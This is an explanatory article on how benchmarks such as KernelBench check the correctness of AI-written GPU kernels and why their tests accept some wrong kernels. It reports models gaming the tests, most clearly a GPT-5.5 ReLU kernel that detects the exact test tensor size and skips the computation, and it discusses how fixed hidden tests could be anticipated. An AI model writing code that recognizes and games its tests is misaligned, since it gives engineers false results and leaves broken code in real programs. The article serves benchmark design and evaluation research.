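# Weak test suites as correctness checks for AI-optimized code

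## How generated GPU kernels are tested for correctness

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU) and computes one operation, such as the product of two matrices, or several operations fused into one. Kernels do the arithmetic in modern neural networks. Writing fast kernels is specialist work, and language models now do some of it. An engineer or an automated system gives the model a slow, trusted implementation, and the model returns a faster program that should compute the same thing.

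The usual way to test a generated GPU kernel is to run it and a trusted implementation on the same few random inputs, and accept the kernel if its outputs are close to the trusted ones. The trusted implementation is the *reference*, the generated kernel is the *candidate*, and the procedure that accepts or rejects the candidate is the *correctness check*. The check takes little compute and catches many broken kernels, but it also accepts some wrong ones because of the details of what it compares.

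### What a faster kernel is worth, and how a model comes to write one

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, each executing the same code on a different piece of the data. Many operations spend most of their time moving numbers between the chip's small fast memory and its large slow memory, rather than on arithmetic. PyTorch, the Python library in which most of the references here are written, launches a separate kernel for each operation by default, and each kernel reads its input from slow memory and writes its output back. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GELU, a formula that networks apply to every number in a tensor (a multidimensional array). The paper's PyTorch reference for GELU launches seven kernels. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a single kernel that reads the data once and carries out all seven steps, and it ran 8.5 times as fast with correct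 results.

Speedups like that save money because the same kernels run over and over. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's announcement of *KernelBench*, the benchmark described below, cites an estimate that ChatGPT alone uses more than half a million kilowatt-hours a day. If energy use falls in step with running time, a 5% speedup there would save about 25,000 kilowatt-hours daily. Human experts can also take years to produce efficient kernels. The Transformer architecture, which underlies today's language models, was five years old when FlashAttention, an efficient kernel for its central operation, came out in 2022. Adapting FlashAttention to NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs took until two years after the chips' release.

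Programmers write kernels in several languages. CUDA is NVIDIA's form of C++, in which the programmer specifies what each thread does. Triton is embedded in Python and works on blocks of data, leaving more of the memory handling to a compiler. The reference is ordinary PyTorch code, which people trust largely because it is shorter and easier to read than CUDA or Triton code.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern for asking a model to write replacement code. Its prompt opens with "You write custom CUDA kernels to replace the pytorch operators" and shows one worked example, the addition of two vectors. It then gives the reference, a Python class named Model, and two short functions, one that generates the random test inputs and one that generates the parameters for setting up the network. The model must answer with a class named ModelNew, and it may replace any operations,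 fuse them or change the algorithm. Because the prompt includes the input-generating function, it reveals the exact size of the test tensors and the rule for drawing their values.

In a second set-up, the model receives compiler errors, the correctness verdict and running times, and revises its kernel for up to ten rounds. With this feedback, the share of three-to-six-operation tasks on which DeepSeek-R1 produced a kernel that passed the check and ran faster than PyTorch rose from 36% to 72%. The correctness check therefore guides the model's revisions as well as grading the final kernel, and the feedback doesn't prompt the model to fix errors the check misses.

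### Why a correct kernel need not match bit for bit

Requiring a kernel's outputs to be identical to the reference outputs would reject good kernels, because computers do not do exact arithmetic on real numbers. They store a number in floating-point form, as a sign, an exponent, and a *significand* (or mantissa) that holds the leading binary digits. After each operation, the hardware rounds the result to a number that the format can hold.

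Rounding makes the order of additions matter. The common 32-bit format, fp32, has 24 significant binary digits, so it can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) but only the even ones from there to 2²⁵. If a = 16,777,216, b = 1 and c = 1, then a + b should be 16,777,217, but fp32 cannot hold that number and the hardware rounds it back to 16,777,216. The same happens when c is added, so (a + b) + c = 16,777,216. But b + c is 2, and fp32 can hold a + 2 exactly, so a + (b + c) = 16,777,218.

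Fast kernels often reorder additions. One KernelBench task multiplies a 256-by-131,072 matrix by a 131,072-by-256 matrix, so each output number is a sum of 131,072 products. A simple kernel assigns each output to one thread, which adds the products in order. A faster kernel splits the sum among many threads and then adds their subtotals. Both results are correct, but their last digits will usually differ. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) note warns that the library's own results aren't guaranteed to match bit for bit. For example, the first product in a batched matrix multiplication may differ slightly from the same product computed alone.

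How much difference to expect depends on the number format. For each format, the table lists the number of bits stored for the significand and the *unit roundoff*, the largest relative error that a single rounding to the nearest number can cause (ignoring numbers too large or too tiny for the format). The first significant digit of a binary number is always 1, so the formats do not store it, and fp32 gets 24 significant digits from 23 stored bits.

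| Format | Bits in all | Stored significand bits | Unit roundoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 32 | 23 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 0.00000006 |
| TF32 | 19 | 10 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.0005 |
| fp16 | 16 | 10 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.0005 |
| bf16 | 16 | 7 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.004 |

The two 16-bit formats, bf16 and fp16, are together called "half precision". Bf16 has the same 8 exponent bits as fp32, and therefore the same range, but less precision. Fp16 is more precise than bf16 but has a much narrower range. TF32 is mainly a format for computation. Its numbers are stored in memory as fp32, but the Tensor Cores (the units in NVIDIA GPUs that multiply small blocks of matrices at high speed) read only the first 10 bits of each mantissa. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly say that TF32 has a 19-bit mantissa. The whole number is 19 bits long, with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 10 for the mantissa.

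### KernelBench's check, step by step

KernelBench consists of 250 problems. A hundred of them are single operations, a hundred are short sequences that a good kernel can fuse, and fifty are complete networks. Each problem fixes one *shape* for every input, meaning the list of the tensor's dimensions, and only the numbers inside vary. The check then goes like this:

1. The evaluation program compiles the candidate. Code that does not compile fails.
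2. It builds the reference and the candidate with the same random weights. This takes some care: the program has to reset the random-number generator to the same seed before building each of the two. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports apparent errors of 140% on three perfectly good convolution kernels when this step was missing.
3. It draws a set of random inputs at the fixed shape and runs both programs on them.
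4. It rejects the candidate if the output has the wrong shape. Otherwise it compares the two outputs number by number, using a PyTorch function called torch.allclose.
5. It repeats the draw and the comparison until it has used five sets of inputs. The candidate must pass on all five.

Speed counts only for kernels that pass this check. The headline score is the fraction of problems on which a model's kernel passes and runs faster than PyTorch.

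The function torch.allclose takes two tensors, x and y, and accepts when every pair of corresponding numbers satisfies

|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol · |y|

Here atol is the *absolute tolerance*, a fixed allowance, and rtol is the *relative tolerance*, an allowance that grows with the size of the reference value. If both are 0.01, the candidate may be off by 1.01 when the reference value is 100, by 0.02 when it is 1, and by about 0.01 when it is 0.001, an error ten times the value itself. For small outputs, the absolute tolerance makes up nearly all of the allowance, so a relative error of several hundred percent can pass.

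The formula is not symmetric, and researchers assign x and y differently. Zhang and colleagues put the reference second, so the relative allowance scales with the trusted value. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, put the candidate second, so candidate outputs that are too large slightly increase the allowance. The effect is negligible at tolerances of 1% or less.

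According to the lab's announcement, the test uses five inputs mostly for speed, but Ouyang and colleagues also compared the results for 100 generated kernels on five and on 100 random inputs. Seventeen kernels did not compile, ten crashed and four returned the wrong shape. Of the other 69, 50 passed on every input and 19 failed on every input, so the extra 95 inputs changed no verdict. This is decent evidence that five inputs work about as well as 100 from the same distribution at the same shape. It is weak evidence about errors that this distribution rarely or never triggers, since 100 inputs would miss those too. The kernels also date from early 2025, when models often made crude errors.

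### The thresholds and version 0.1

In its announcement, the lab set both tolerances at 10⁻² and called this "a generous threshold enabling precision changes and alternative algorithms". The fp32 tolerance was later tightened. Wang and colleagues give the current KernelBench thresholds as 10⁻⁴ for fp32 and 10⁻² for fp16 and bf16. They describe these as a common standard in the field, chosen by experience and with little evidence about what they mean for a network that uses the kernel. Zhang and colleagues use a looser fp32 threshold of 10⁻³, because rounding error in long sums can exceed 10⁻⁴ in a correct kernel.

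KernelBench's tolerances can be compared with the defaults in PyTorch's own testing function, assert_close. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) lists the default relative tolerances as 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ for fp32, 10⁻³ for fp16 and 1.6 × 10⁻² for bf16, each with an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁵. The blogger drisspg (2025) explains that these defaults allow only for rounding error. KernelBench's first relative tolerance for fp32 was about 7,700 times as wide as PyTorch's, and the current one is about 77 times as wide. For bf16, KernelBench's relative tolerance is slightly stricter than PyTorch's, but its absolute tolerance is a thousand times looser.

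For *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, also removed flawed tasks, including those whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01. METR reasoned that floating-point error would swamp the signal at that scale. With an absolute tolerance of 0.01, a candidate kernel that returns only zeros passes such a task.

METR's filters removed 43 tasks, and the Stanford Scaling Intelligence lab responded with a revised benchmark, described in its *KernelBench v0.1* post. Where possible, the lab fixed tasks instead of removing them. One group of tasks had applied a softmax (a function that rescales a list of numbers to sum to 1) to a list with a single entry, so the answer was always 1. Some recurrent networks had carried hidden state over between calls and now take it as an explicit input. Zhang and colleagues found three tasks that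 survived the repairs even though their correct output is zero for every possible input. One of them replaces all positive numbers with zero and then does the same to all negative numbers.

Version 0.1 also made the tensors much larger. Dozens of the old problems had finished in microseconds, so their timings mostly reflected the fixed time needed to launch a kernel rather than the quality of the code. The lab resized the problems in the first two levels to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100, a data-center GPU. The ReLU task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds, and its input is now 4096 by 393,216, about 1.6 billion numbers.

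The addition most relevant to correctness was rand_mix, an optional function that draws test inputs from a pool of different distributions, some of them heavy-tailed or strictly positive. Unless the user turns it on, each kernel is still tested on inputs of one shape from one distribution, as it was before the revision. According to the post, the default is the standard normal distribution, while the ReLU problem that Zhang and colleagues reproduce draws its inputs uniformly between 0 and 1.

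### False acceptance, equivalence and the choices in between

A *false acceptance* is a wrong candidate that passes the correctness check. A candidate is correct if it is *equivalent* to the reference, meaning that their outputs agree on every permitted input under a stated definition of equality. Equality might mean identical bits, agreement within a tolerance, or agreement if the arithmetic were exact, and a kernel can satisfy one of these definitions but violate another.

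People disagree about which inputs count as "permitted". The Stanford lab fixed the shapes on purpose because it wanted specialized kernels, so a kernel that works only for 4096-by-393,216 tensors is correct by the rules of the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues defend the same choice, arguing that hand-written kernels get their speed from knowing the dimensions in advance. An engineer who puts that kernel into a program with tensors of other sizes will not consider it correct. There is less disagreement about input values, since a ReLU kernel that works only on positive numbers is useless.

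Five inputs can show that a candidate is not equivalent to its reference. They cannot show that it is, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide equivalence for arbitrary programs. What the check can detect depends on a handful of choices, and KernelBench is not alone in making them. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, describes the same design in two other benchmarks, TritonBench and GEAK: the number of inputs varies, while shape, data type and tolerance stay fixed for each kernel. A kernel that passes such a test, according to *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), can still be wrong on extreme inputs or at another shape, compute secretly in low precision, mishandle infinities, or give different answers from run to run. Wrong code can get through at each of these choices:

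- **Values.** The inputs come from a single random distribution, so the check never exercises code that matters only for numbers outside it, such as negative, huge or non-finite ones (infinities and NaN, "not a number").
- **Sizes.** Every tensor has one shape and every layer one group of settings, and an error that needs a different length or a different parameter stays hidden.
- **Tolerance.** Any mistake that moves the output by less than the allowance counts as rounding.
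- **Data type.** The check runs in one number format and looks only at the final output, so a candidate can fail in other formats, or do its internal arithmetic with fewer digits than the reference, and still pass.
- **Number of runs.** The candidate runs once on each of five inputs, which gives an intermittent error few chances to appear, and even a kernel that computes nothing can pass if its output memory still holds the reference's answer.

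## Test values that leave wrong computations undetected

A ReLU kernel has to replace negative numbers with zero, but KernelBench tests it only on inputs between 0 and 1, none of which are negative. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for this task that returns its input unchanged, and the output matches the reference exactly. Because the GPU has no work to do, the kernel scored a 374-fold speedup, the largest that Zhang and colleagues observed in the benchmark.

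The code takes this shortcut only if the tensor has exactly 4096 rows and 393,216 columns, the size used in the test. At any other size it runs a correct, ordinary ReLU kernel. The error appears only with negative numbers at the original size, so a tester would miss it by trying negative numbers at a different size or more positive numbers at the original size. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the test inputs by −1, the kernel's largest error was 1.0, about as large as those inputs allow.

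They call this deliberate exploitation of the test, and the guard is good evidence for that. A tensor's size gives no information about the signs of its entries, so the guard makes sense only as a way to recognize the test. The prompt included the function that generates the test's inputs.

At least one early KernelBench task included negative inputs. Sakana AI's *The AI CUDA Engineer*, an archive of generated kernels, reproduces the task for SELU, a function that multiplies positive numbers by a constant and applies an exponential formula to negative ones. The task drew its inputs from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. If all the inputs had been between 0 and 1, a kernel could have left out the exponential formula and still passed.

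### A variance formula that works only on convenient numbers

Narrow test inputs can also hide an honest numerical mistake. One KernelBench task applies a smooth activation function called Swish, adds a bias, and then applies group normalization (GroupNorm), which subtracts the mean of a group of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. To do this the kernel needs the variance, and there are two textbook formulas for it:

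Var(x) = E[(x − μ)²] = E[x²] − (E[x])²

Here E means the average and μ is the mean. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic. The first takes two passes over the data, one to find the mean and one to average the squared differences from it. The second, which GPT-5.5 used, takes one pass because the kernel can add up x and x² together.

Subtracting (E[x])² from E[x²] can give an inaccurate variance. Suppose the numbers have mean 1000 and variance 1. Then E[x²] is 1,000,001 and (E[x])² is 1,000,000. Near one million, neighboring fp32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so storing each value can introduce an error of about 0.03. Together, the two errors can put the difference, which should be 1, off by about 6%, even if every earlier step was exact.

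The earlier steps aren't exact either. The sum of 1024 such squares is about a billion, where neighboring fp32 numbers are 64 apart. If the kernel adds the squares one at a time, each of the hundreds of later additions can be off by up to 32, which is about 0.03 after division by 1024.

With a mean of 10,000, E[x²] is 100,000,001, which fp32 rounds to 100,000,000, so the computed variance is 0. Numerical analysts call this *catastrophic cancellation*. GroupNorm adds a small constant, typically 10⁻⁵, before taking the square root, so the kernel would divide by about 0.003 instead of 1, and its output would be about 300 times too large. The two-pass formula avoids this cancellation by subtracting the mean before squaring, so it only squares small numbers.

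The check allows an error of 0.002 for an output of 1. GPT-5.5's kernel was off by less than 0.0001 on the standard inputs, but its largest error was 0.236 when the inputs were multiplied by 3 and 0.089 when they were multiplied by 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the first failure to larger numbers and the second to a variance close to zero. Larger numbers alone can't fully explain the first failure, because tripling every value also triples the spread and leaves the relative error about the same. In this task, however, rescaling the input can change the ratio of mean to spread, because the task applies a curved function and adds a fixed bias before it normalizes.

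They also report that models keep using the one-pass formula because it needs less memory traffic. Another GPT-5.5 kernel, which the paper presents as a successful optimization, uses the same formula. In that kernel, an earlier step limits the numbers to between −1 and 1, so their mean can't be large.

### Testing at four scales

The ReLU and GroupNorm kernels both failed a hidden test suite that Zhang and colleagues added to KernelBench. The suite takes each task's standard inputs and multiplies them by four different factors:

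| Factor | Range of uniform inputs | Errors it targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | Ordinary mistakes |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | Overflow, rounding error in sums of larger numbers |
| 0.01 | 0 to 0.01 | Underflow, division by a very small variance |
| −1 | −1 to 0 | Shortcuts that assume positive numbers |

The suite changes only floating-point tensors, not integers. Zeros stay zero, so a triangular matrix remains triangular. Tensor sizes also stay fixed, because the paper treats specialization to one size as legitimate. If the reference produces an error or a non-finite value at some scale, the suite drops that combination, which happened in 2 of 1000 cases. A kernel must pass at every remaining scale to count as correct.

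Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot AI each wrote five kernels per problem, and the researchers ran them on an NVIDIA H200 GPU. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model's kernel passed the standard test and failed the hidden suite. Only the hidden suite had an effect on 29 of these problems, while on the other 6, a faster PyTorch baseline, the paper's other correction, also cut at least one model's speedup by half or more.

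Of the 35 problems, 26 are single operations, 7 are short sequences and 2 are complete networks. Most of the failures showed up with negated inputs, and about 30% of those also showed up at one of the other scales.

These figures count problems for which at least one of the seven models produced a bad kernel, so they don't give the chance that a particular accepted kernel is wrong. Most models also had a correct kernel among their five attempts. Even with the hidden suite, GPT-5.5 solved 99 of the 100 single-operation problems.

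But the speed score uses the fastest kernel that passes, and a kernel that skips computation tends to be the fastest. With a weak test, the score can therefore come from an incorrect kernel even when a correct one is available. On single operations, the hidden suite lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup over ordinary fp32 PyTorch from 1.37 to 1.17.

### Kernels that passed at all four scales

Zhang and colleagues then looked for wrong kernels that the hidden suite had missed. They had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, judge whether each of the 453 kernels that passed the suite and still beat PyTorch was legitimate. Each model was given the reference, the kernel's source code, and its measured speed and memory use. Both flagged the same six kernels. After reviewing these by hand, the researchers cleared two that had only fixed a loop's length to the tested size and classed the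 other four as exploits.

The clearest error among the four is in a kernel by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 for the hinge loss, a measure of how badly a classifier's predictions fit the true labels. The task has a table of predictions p with 32,768 rows and 32,768 columns, and a list of 32,768 labels t, each +1 or −1. The reference multiplies each prediction by the label for its *column*, subtracts the product from 1, replaces negative results with zero, and averages everything into a single number:

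loss = mean over i, j of max(0, 1 − pᵢⱼ · tⱼ)

Kimi's kernel uses the label for the *row*, tᵢ, instead. On the test inputs this makes almost no difference. The predictions lie between 0 and 1, so 1 − p · t is never negative and the loss is 1 minus the average of p · t. The predictions in any row or column average very nearly ½, so both versions give about 1 minus half the average label.

For an n-by-n table of uniform predictions, the calculated difference between the two results is typically about 0.4/n. With n = 32,768, that is roughly 0.00001, far below the allowed error of about 0.002. With n = 128, it would be about 0.003, and five random inputs would probably expose the bug. Large tensors make timings more reliable, but here they also weaken the correctness test. A kernel that always returned 1 without reading any data would typically be within 0.003 of the right answer.

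Rescaling doesn't help, because rows and columns still look alike. Multiplying by −1 has no effect on this task, because the labels are also floating-point numbers and the suite negates them too. Both factors change sign, so their product stays the same.

METR had already noticed that losses and averages depend less on the random seed as tensors grow, and fixed some tasks by randomizing the variance of the inputs. That wouldn't expose the wrong index in Kimi's kernel either, but a test with perfect predictions would. If every prediction equals the label for its column, the true loss is 0, but the kernel returns about 1.

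The other three kernels are much closer to correct. GPT-5.5 wrote one for the cumulative product, in which each output is the product of all the inputs in its row up to that position. The kernel fills the output with zeros in advance and stops working on a row as soon as the running product is exactly zero. Multiplying by random numbers between 0 and 1 shrinks the product by a factor of about 2.7 per step on average. After about a hundred steps, the product is too small for fp32 and underflows to zero. Each row has 32,768 entries, so the kernel skips nearly all of them and runs 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

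The loop stops only when the product has reached zero, and zero times any finite number is zero, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's objection that the kernel would fail on inputs of 1 or more is wrong. The kernel gives a wrong answer only if an infinity or NaN comes after the zero, as stated in GPT-5.5's verdict. For finite inputs, the test values inflate the kernel's measured speed but don't hide a wrong answer.

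The paper's explanation of why this kernel passed also contains a small error. The paper says the products underflow at all four scales, but at three times the standard scale they tend to grow by about 10% per step and eventually overflow to infinity. According to a footnote, the researchers dropped that scale from this problem's tests because the reference output was not finite.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash replaced a calculation with a constant in a network called NetVLAD, which summarizes a set of feature vectors by sorting them into K clusters. The network produces one vector per cluster, scales each to length 1, joins them end to end, and divides the result by its overall length. If all K vectors have length 1, the overall length is

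√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √K

so the kernel multiplies by 1/√K and never computes the length. The test has K = 32 and random inputs that give every cluster a usable vector, so the shortcut is accurate. It fails when some cluster's vector is zero or too small to scale to length 1. If only 8 of the 32 vectors had length 1 and the rest were zero, the true overall length would be √8, and the kernel's output would be half as large as it should be. The saving was small, with a speedup of 1.1.

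The last of the four is an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a hidden state from one step to the next. The reference starts from a random state, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's version starts from zeros. After 512 steps the starting state has almost no influence on the output, so the difference falls within the tolerance. The reference draws new random numbers when no state is supplied, so its own output isn't exactly reproducible. The speedup was 1.02, and Zhang and colleagues call the case borderline.

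The audit doesn't show that the other 449 kernels were correct. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34 of them, mostly over edge cases such as NaN handling. Claude alone flagged 8 transposed-convolution kernels, which the paper describes as incorrect algebraic simplifications whose outputs happen to fall within tolerance. If so, they are false acceptances, though the paper doesn't count them as exploits. Both judges were also among the seven models that wrote the kernels, and at least one of their explanations was wrong.

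To see whether the models had used details from the prompt, the researchers removed the input-generating code and test settings from the prompts for the four affected problems and asked for new kernels. None of the new kernels had the old flaws. This is consistent with the models tailoring their code to the test, but the paper doesn't report a comparison with new kernels written from the original prompt. A second attempt might have fixed Kimi's indexing mistake even with the prompt unchanged.

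### Fixed factors and broader distributions

The paper acknowledges that its four transformations are fixed, so a model could anticipate them. This would be easy for ReLU, because every number in a test tensor has the same sign, whichever factor the suite applies. A kernel could pass at all four scales by checking only the first number, then returning the input if that number is positive and zeros if it is negative. Almost all real tensors contain both signs, so the kernel would fail on them. The scaled uniform inputs also never exceed 3 in absolute value, so they can't reproduce the cancellation in the example with mean 1000.

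Drawing from several distributions closes some of these gaps. The optional rand_mix function from Stanford Scaling Intelligence includes a normal distribution and a uniform one from −1 to 1, and either would expose the ReLU shortcut at the original size. Such tests would miss the shortcut only if the new distributions were never used at the tested size or contained no negative numbers, although Zhang and colleagues say that varying distributions, as earlier work did, can't catch it. *RESOLVE* (2026), a system for validating GPU kernels, draws inputs from ten families of distributions, chosen to suit each operation.

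Independent random draws can still miss errors like the wrong index in the hinge loss, however many distributions a tester uses. Catching them requires structured inputs, such as predictions that match their labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a language model read each kernel, guess how it might fail, and write inputs to trigger the failure. They also warn against telling the kernel-writing model which hidden tests it failed, since it could then adjust to those tests without fixing the bug.

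### Tasks with a constant answer

A kernel that ignores its input is sometimes correct. The clearest examples are the three KernelBench problems whose output is always zero. GPT-5.5 solved all three by returning zeros, with speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x.

One of them multiplies two matrices and then takes the largest number in each row, which leaves one number per row. The next step subtracts the row's mean, which is that same number, so the result is always zero, and the final GELU function maps zero to zero. A kernel that returns zeros here, or in the problem that zeroes out first the positive and then the negative numbers, is equivalent to its reference on all finite inputs, so the flaw is in the task.

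The third problem applies GroupNorm and then averages the result. GroupNorm subtracts the mean of each group, then PyTorch's version multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. The benchmark leaves these at their initial values of 1 and 0, so the average is zero. Training changes them, and the average is then generally not zero, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the result when they say it holds for any weights. Returning zeros is correct for the network in the test but wrong for most trained versions of it.

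The zero kernel's output is correct in the first two problems, so no choice of input values can catch it. The researchers therefore looked for bad tasks by running each reference with three random seeds at all four scales and checking whether the output ever changed. Only these three problems gave a constant output at every scale, and the researchers excluded them from the scores. At the standard scale alone, more problems seemed to have constant outputs. Most were deep untrained networks whose outputs were so small that rounding error dominated them.

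Tasks whose output is constant only for the test inputs are more dangerous for a correctness check than tasks whose output is always constant. One example, which METR mentions among the tasks it filtered out, is relu(x − 2). If x lies between 0 and 1, x − 2 is negative and the output is always zero. A kernel that returns zeros passes, but it is wrong for any x above 2. METR's other example, mean(softmax(x)), is constant for every input, because softmax outputs sum to 1 and their mean depends only on how many there are.

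### Filtering tasks and varying the weights

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, turned METR's filters into a systematic procedure for their own benchmark, robust-kbench. They exclude a task if:

- its outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01;
- its outputs vary by less than 0.01 across random seeds for the model and the input;
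- its outputs are nearly uniform along the tensor's axes;
- changing only the input seed changes the output by less than 0.01; or
- a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judges the reference inefficient or redundant.

They applied these rules to the 200 problems in the first two levels of the original KernelBench. By their tables, 88 problems fail at least one rule, but 62 of those fail only the last one, which concerns speed more than correctness. In one such task, the reference multiplies a full matrix by a diagonal matrix, and a kernel that rescales the rows instead runs 51 times as fast. That kernel is correct, but the comparison is unfair because the reference does so much unnecessary work. Excluding all 88 problems lowered the average speedup of the team's own kernel-writing system from 3.13 to 1.49, so the drop reflects both weak correctness tests and slow baselines.

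Filtering removes tasks on which almost any output would pass, but it doesn't make the remaining tests thorough. For example, ReLU on inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would pass all four output filters, because its outputs are spread evenly over that range and vary within each output and across seeds. GPT-5.5's identity kernel would still match the reference, since ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged.

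robust-kbench also varies what happens inside each task. A kernel has to pass with several random seeds, input settings and *initializations*, meaning rules for setting the network's weights. The linear-layer task, for example, uses two different initialization methods and gives the biases random nonzero values.

Weights are test values too. If all the biases are zero, a kernel that omits them passes. A kernel that omits GroupNorm's learned scale and shift also passes if they are at their starting values of 1 and 0. Rescaling the inputs won't reveal either omission.

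The new benchmark is far smaller than KernelBench, with about a dozen operations taken from image classifiers and language models. In the notes to Sakana AI's *robust-kbench*, the code released with the paper, the developers warn that models may find new ways around the checks and recommend that human experts double-check any large speedup.

### What the 31% estimate measures

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed ten benchmarks for AI agents, found that KernelBench overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points. This is the best-known figure for KernelBench's weakness. The paper doesn't give the share of kernels the standard test accepted or the share that were correct, but if the test accepted 90%, for example, an error of that size would mean that only 59% were correct.

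To get the figure, the researchers took three generated kernels for each single-operation task and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws and write a test for each one. After people checked the tests, the researchers ran them on the kernels that Sakana AI had published from its AI CUDA Engineer project and compared the results with KernelBench's.

The tests covered much more than input values. Zhu and colleagues criticize KernelBench mainly for never changing tensor shapes or memory layouts (the order in which a tensor's numbers sit in memory). The 31 points therefore include kernels that fail only under conditions outside the benchmark's stated scope. Someone who accepts kernels written for a single shape would count fewer of them as wrong. The paper doesn't report how many failures came from values alone.

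The number could also be too low, since o3-mini read only three kernels per task and may have missed flaws that appear only in others. The human check may not have been perfect either. The paper's example of a wrong kernel computes layer normalization, and the authors say that it reads uninitialized memory when there are more threads than numbers to normalize. In the printed code, however, every thread stores a value before the threads add up the stored values, and that value is zero if the thread had no numbers to process, so the error they describe doesn't seem to occur there.

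The estimate is still good evidence that many kernels accepted in early 2025 failed under broader testing. But it covers only one company's kernels for single operations, so it isn't a general error rate for generated kernels.

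## Errors that appear only at untested tensor sizes

KernelBench tests each kernel at a single tensor size, but most kernels contain code that matters only at other sizes. A kernel divides a tensor into blocks of equal length, and most tensors don't divide evenly.

Suppose a kernel processes a tensor of 1000 numbers in blocks of 256. The first three blocks are full, and the fourth has 232 numbers and 24 empty slots. The programmer writes a *mask*, a condition that marks which slots hold real data. When the kernel reads from memory, it puts a padding value in the empty slots instead of reading past the end of the tensor. When it writes its results, it skips those slots so that it doesn't overwrite whatever lies beyond the tensor.

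The padding value must not affect the result, so it should be 0 for a sum, 1 for a product and −∞ for a maximum. A programmer can also get the number of blocks wrong. If the program rounds 1000/256 down to 3, the kernel never computes the last 232 outputs. With 1024 numbers, all four blocks are full, so these mistakes have no effect.

### Softmax with the wrong padding

In Triton, the length of a block must be a power of two. The official tutorial, Triton's *Fused Softmax*, loads each row of a matrix into one block, rounding the length up, so a row of three numbers goes into a block of four. Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides by the sum of the results. The kernel first subtracts the largest number in the row, which prevents overflow and doesn't change the answer. For the row [1, 2, 3], the denominator is

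e⁻² + e⁻¹ + e⁰ = 0.135 + 0.368 + 1 = 1.503

and the largest output is 1/1.503 = 0.665. The tutorial pads with −∞, which adds nothing because e to the power −∞ is 0. If the programmer pads with 0 instead, the fourth slot adds e⁰⁻³ = 0.050. The denominator becomes 1.553, the largest output falls to 0.644, and the three outputs sum to 0.968 instead of 1.

The size of the error also depends on the values. For [−3, −2, −1] the correct outputs are the same as before, but the padding is the largest number in the block, so the top output drops from 0.665 to 0.237. For [11, 12, 13] the padding adds only about 0.000002 to the denominator, too little for most tests to detect. A row of four numbers has no padding, so this error doesn't occur.

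The tutorial tests its kernel on a 1823-by-781 matrix, an irregular size chosen to exercise the padding. KernelBench's softmax task has rows of 393,216 numbers. A kernel that processes each row in blocks of 1024 fills all 384 blocks, so it needs no padding. The same is true for any power-of-two block length up to 131,072.

### How many boundary faults KernelBench misses

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, used *mutation analysis*, a software testing method, to estimate how much the check misses. They made small deliberate changes to correct programs, such as changing a plus to a minus, deleting a bounds check or rounding the number of blocks down, and counted how many of the changed programs the test rejected. They applied these changes to CUDA versions of 188 KernelBench problems and kept only the 7,384 faults for which they had a valid input that exposed the error.

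KernelBench's own inputs, with five seeds and a tolerance of 0.01, missed 16.9% of these faults. They missed 8.7% of the arithmetic faults and 22.9% of the boundary faults, which involve the ends of loops, blocks and tensors. Du and colleagues attribute the boundary misses to tensor sizes that fill every block completely.

Untested tensor sizes can't explain all the missed boundary faults, because about half come from three rules that make a loop skip its first or last item, which changes the computation at any size. The loose tolerance probably hid many of these faults, since dropping one term barely changes a long sum.

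### Sarkar's planted bugs

Sarkar ran a small test of the idea on 24 kernels, 15 of them correct and 9 with a planted bug. Two of the nine were softmax kernels with faulty masks. The test program drew tensor sizes at random from lists of ordinary and awkward lengths, such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1025. It compared each output with a reference computed in 64-bit floating point (fp64) and then rounded to the kernel's own format.

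This test rejected all nine buggy kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. The softmax kernel that pads with 0 failed 13 of 30 tests. It failed 6 of 10 when the program used only awkward sizes, and none of 10 when it used only regular ones. Sarkar then added a correct and a buggy version of FlashAttention, ran all 26 kernels on five types of GPU, and got the same verdicts on each. This is expected, because a wrong padding value or a missing factor is an error on any hardware.

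Sarkar chose the bugs from documented patterns in model-written code and planted them by hand. The study therefore shows that the test can catch these particular mistakes, but, as Sarkar acknowledges, it gives no error rate for any model.

The paper also makes a stronger claim, that the standard fixed-size check passes all nine buggy kernels. This is hard to believe for several of them. One is a GELU kernel that omits the factor 0.5 from the formula

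GELU(x) = 0.5 · x · (1 + erf(x/√2))

where erf is the error function from statistics. Without the factor, every output is twice as large as it should be. At x = 1 the kernel returns 1.683 instead of 0.841, while a tolerance of 0.01, absolute and relative, allows an error of about 0.018. A positive input would have to be below about 0.02 for the doubled output to pass.

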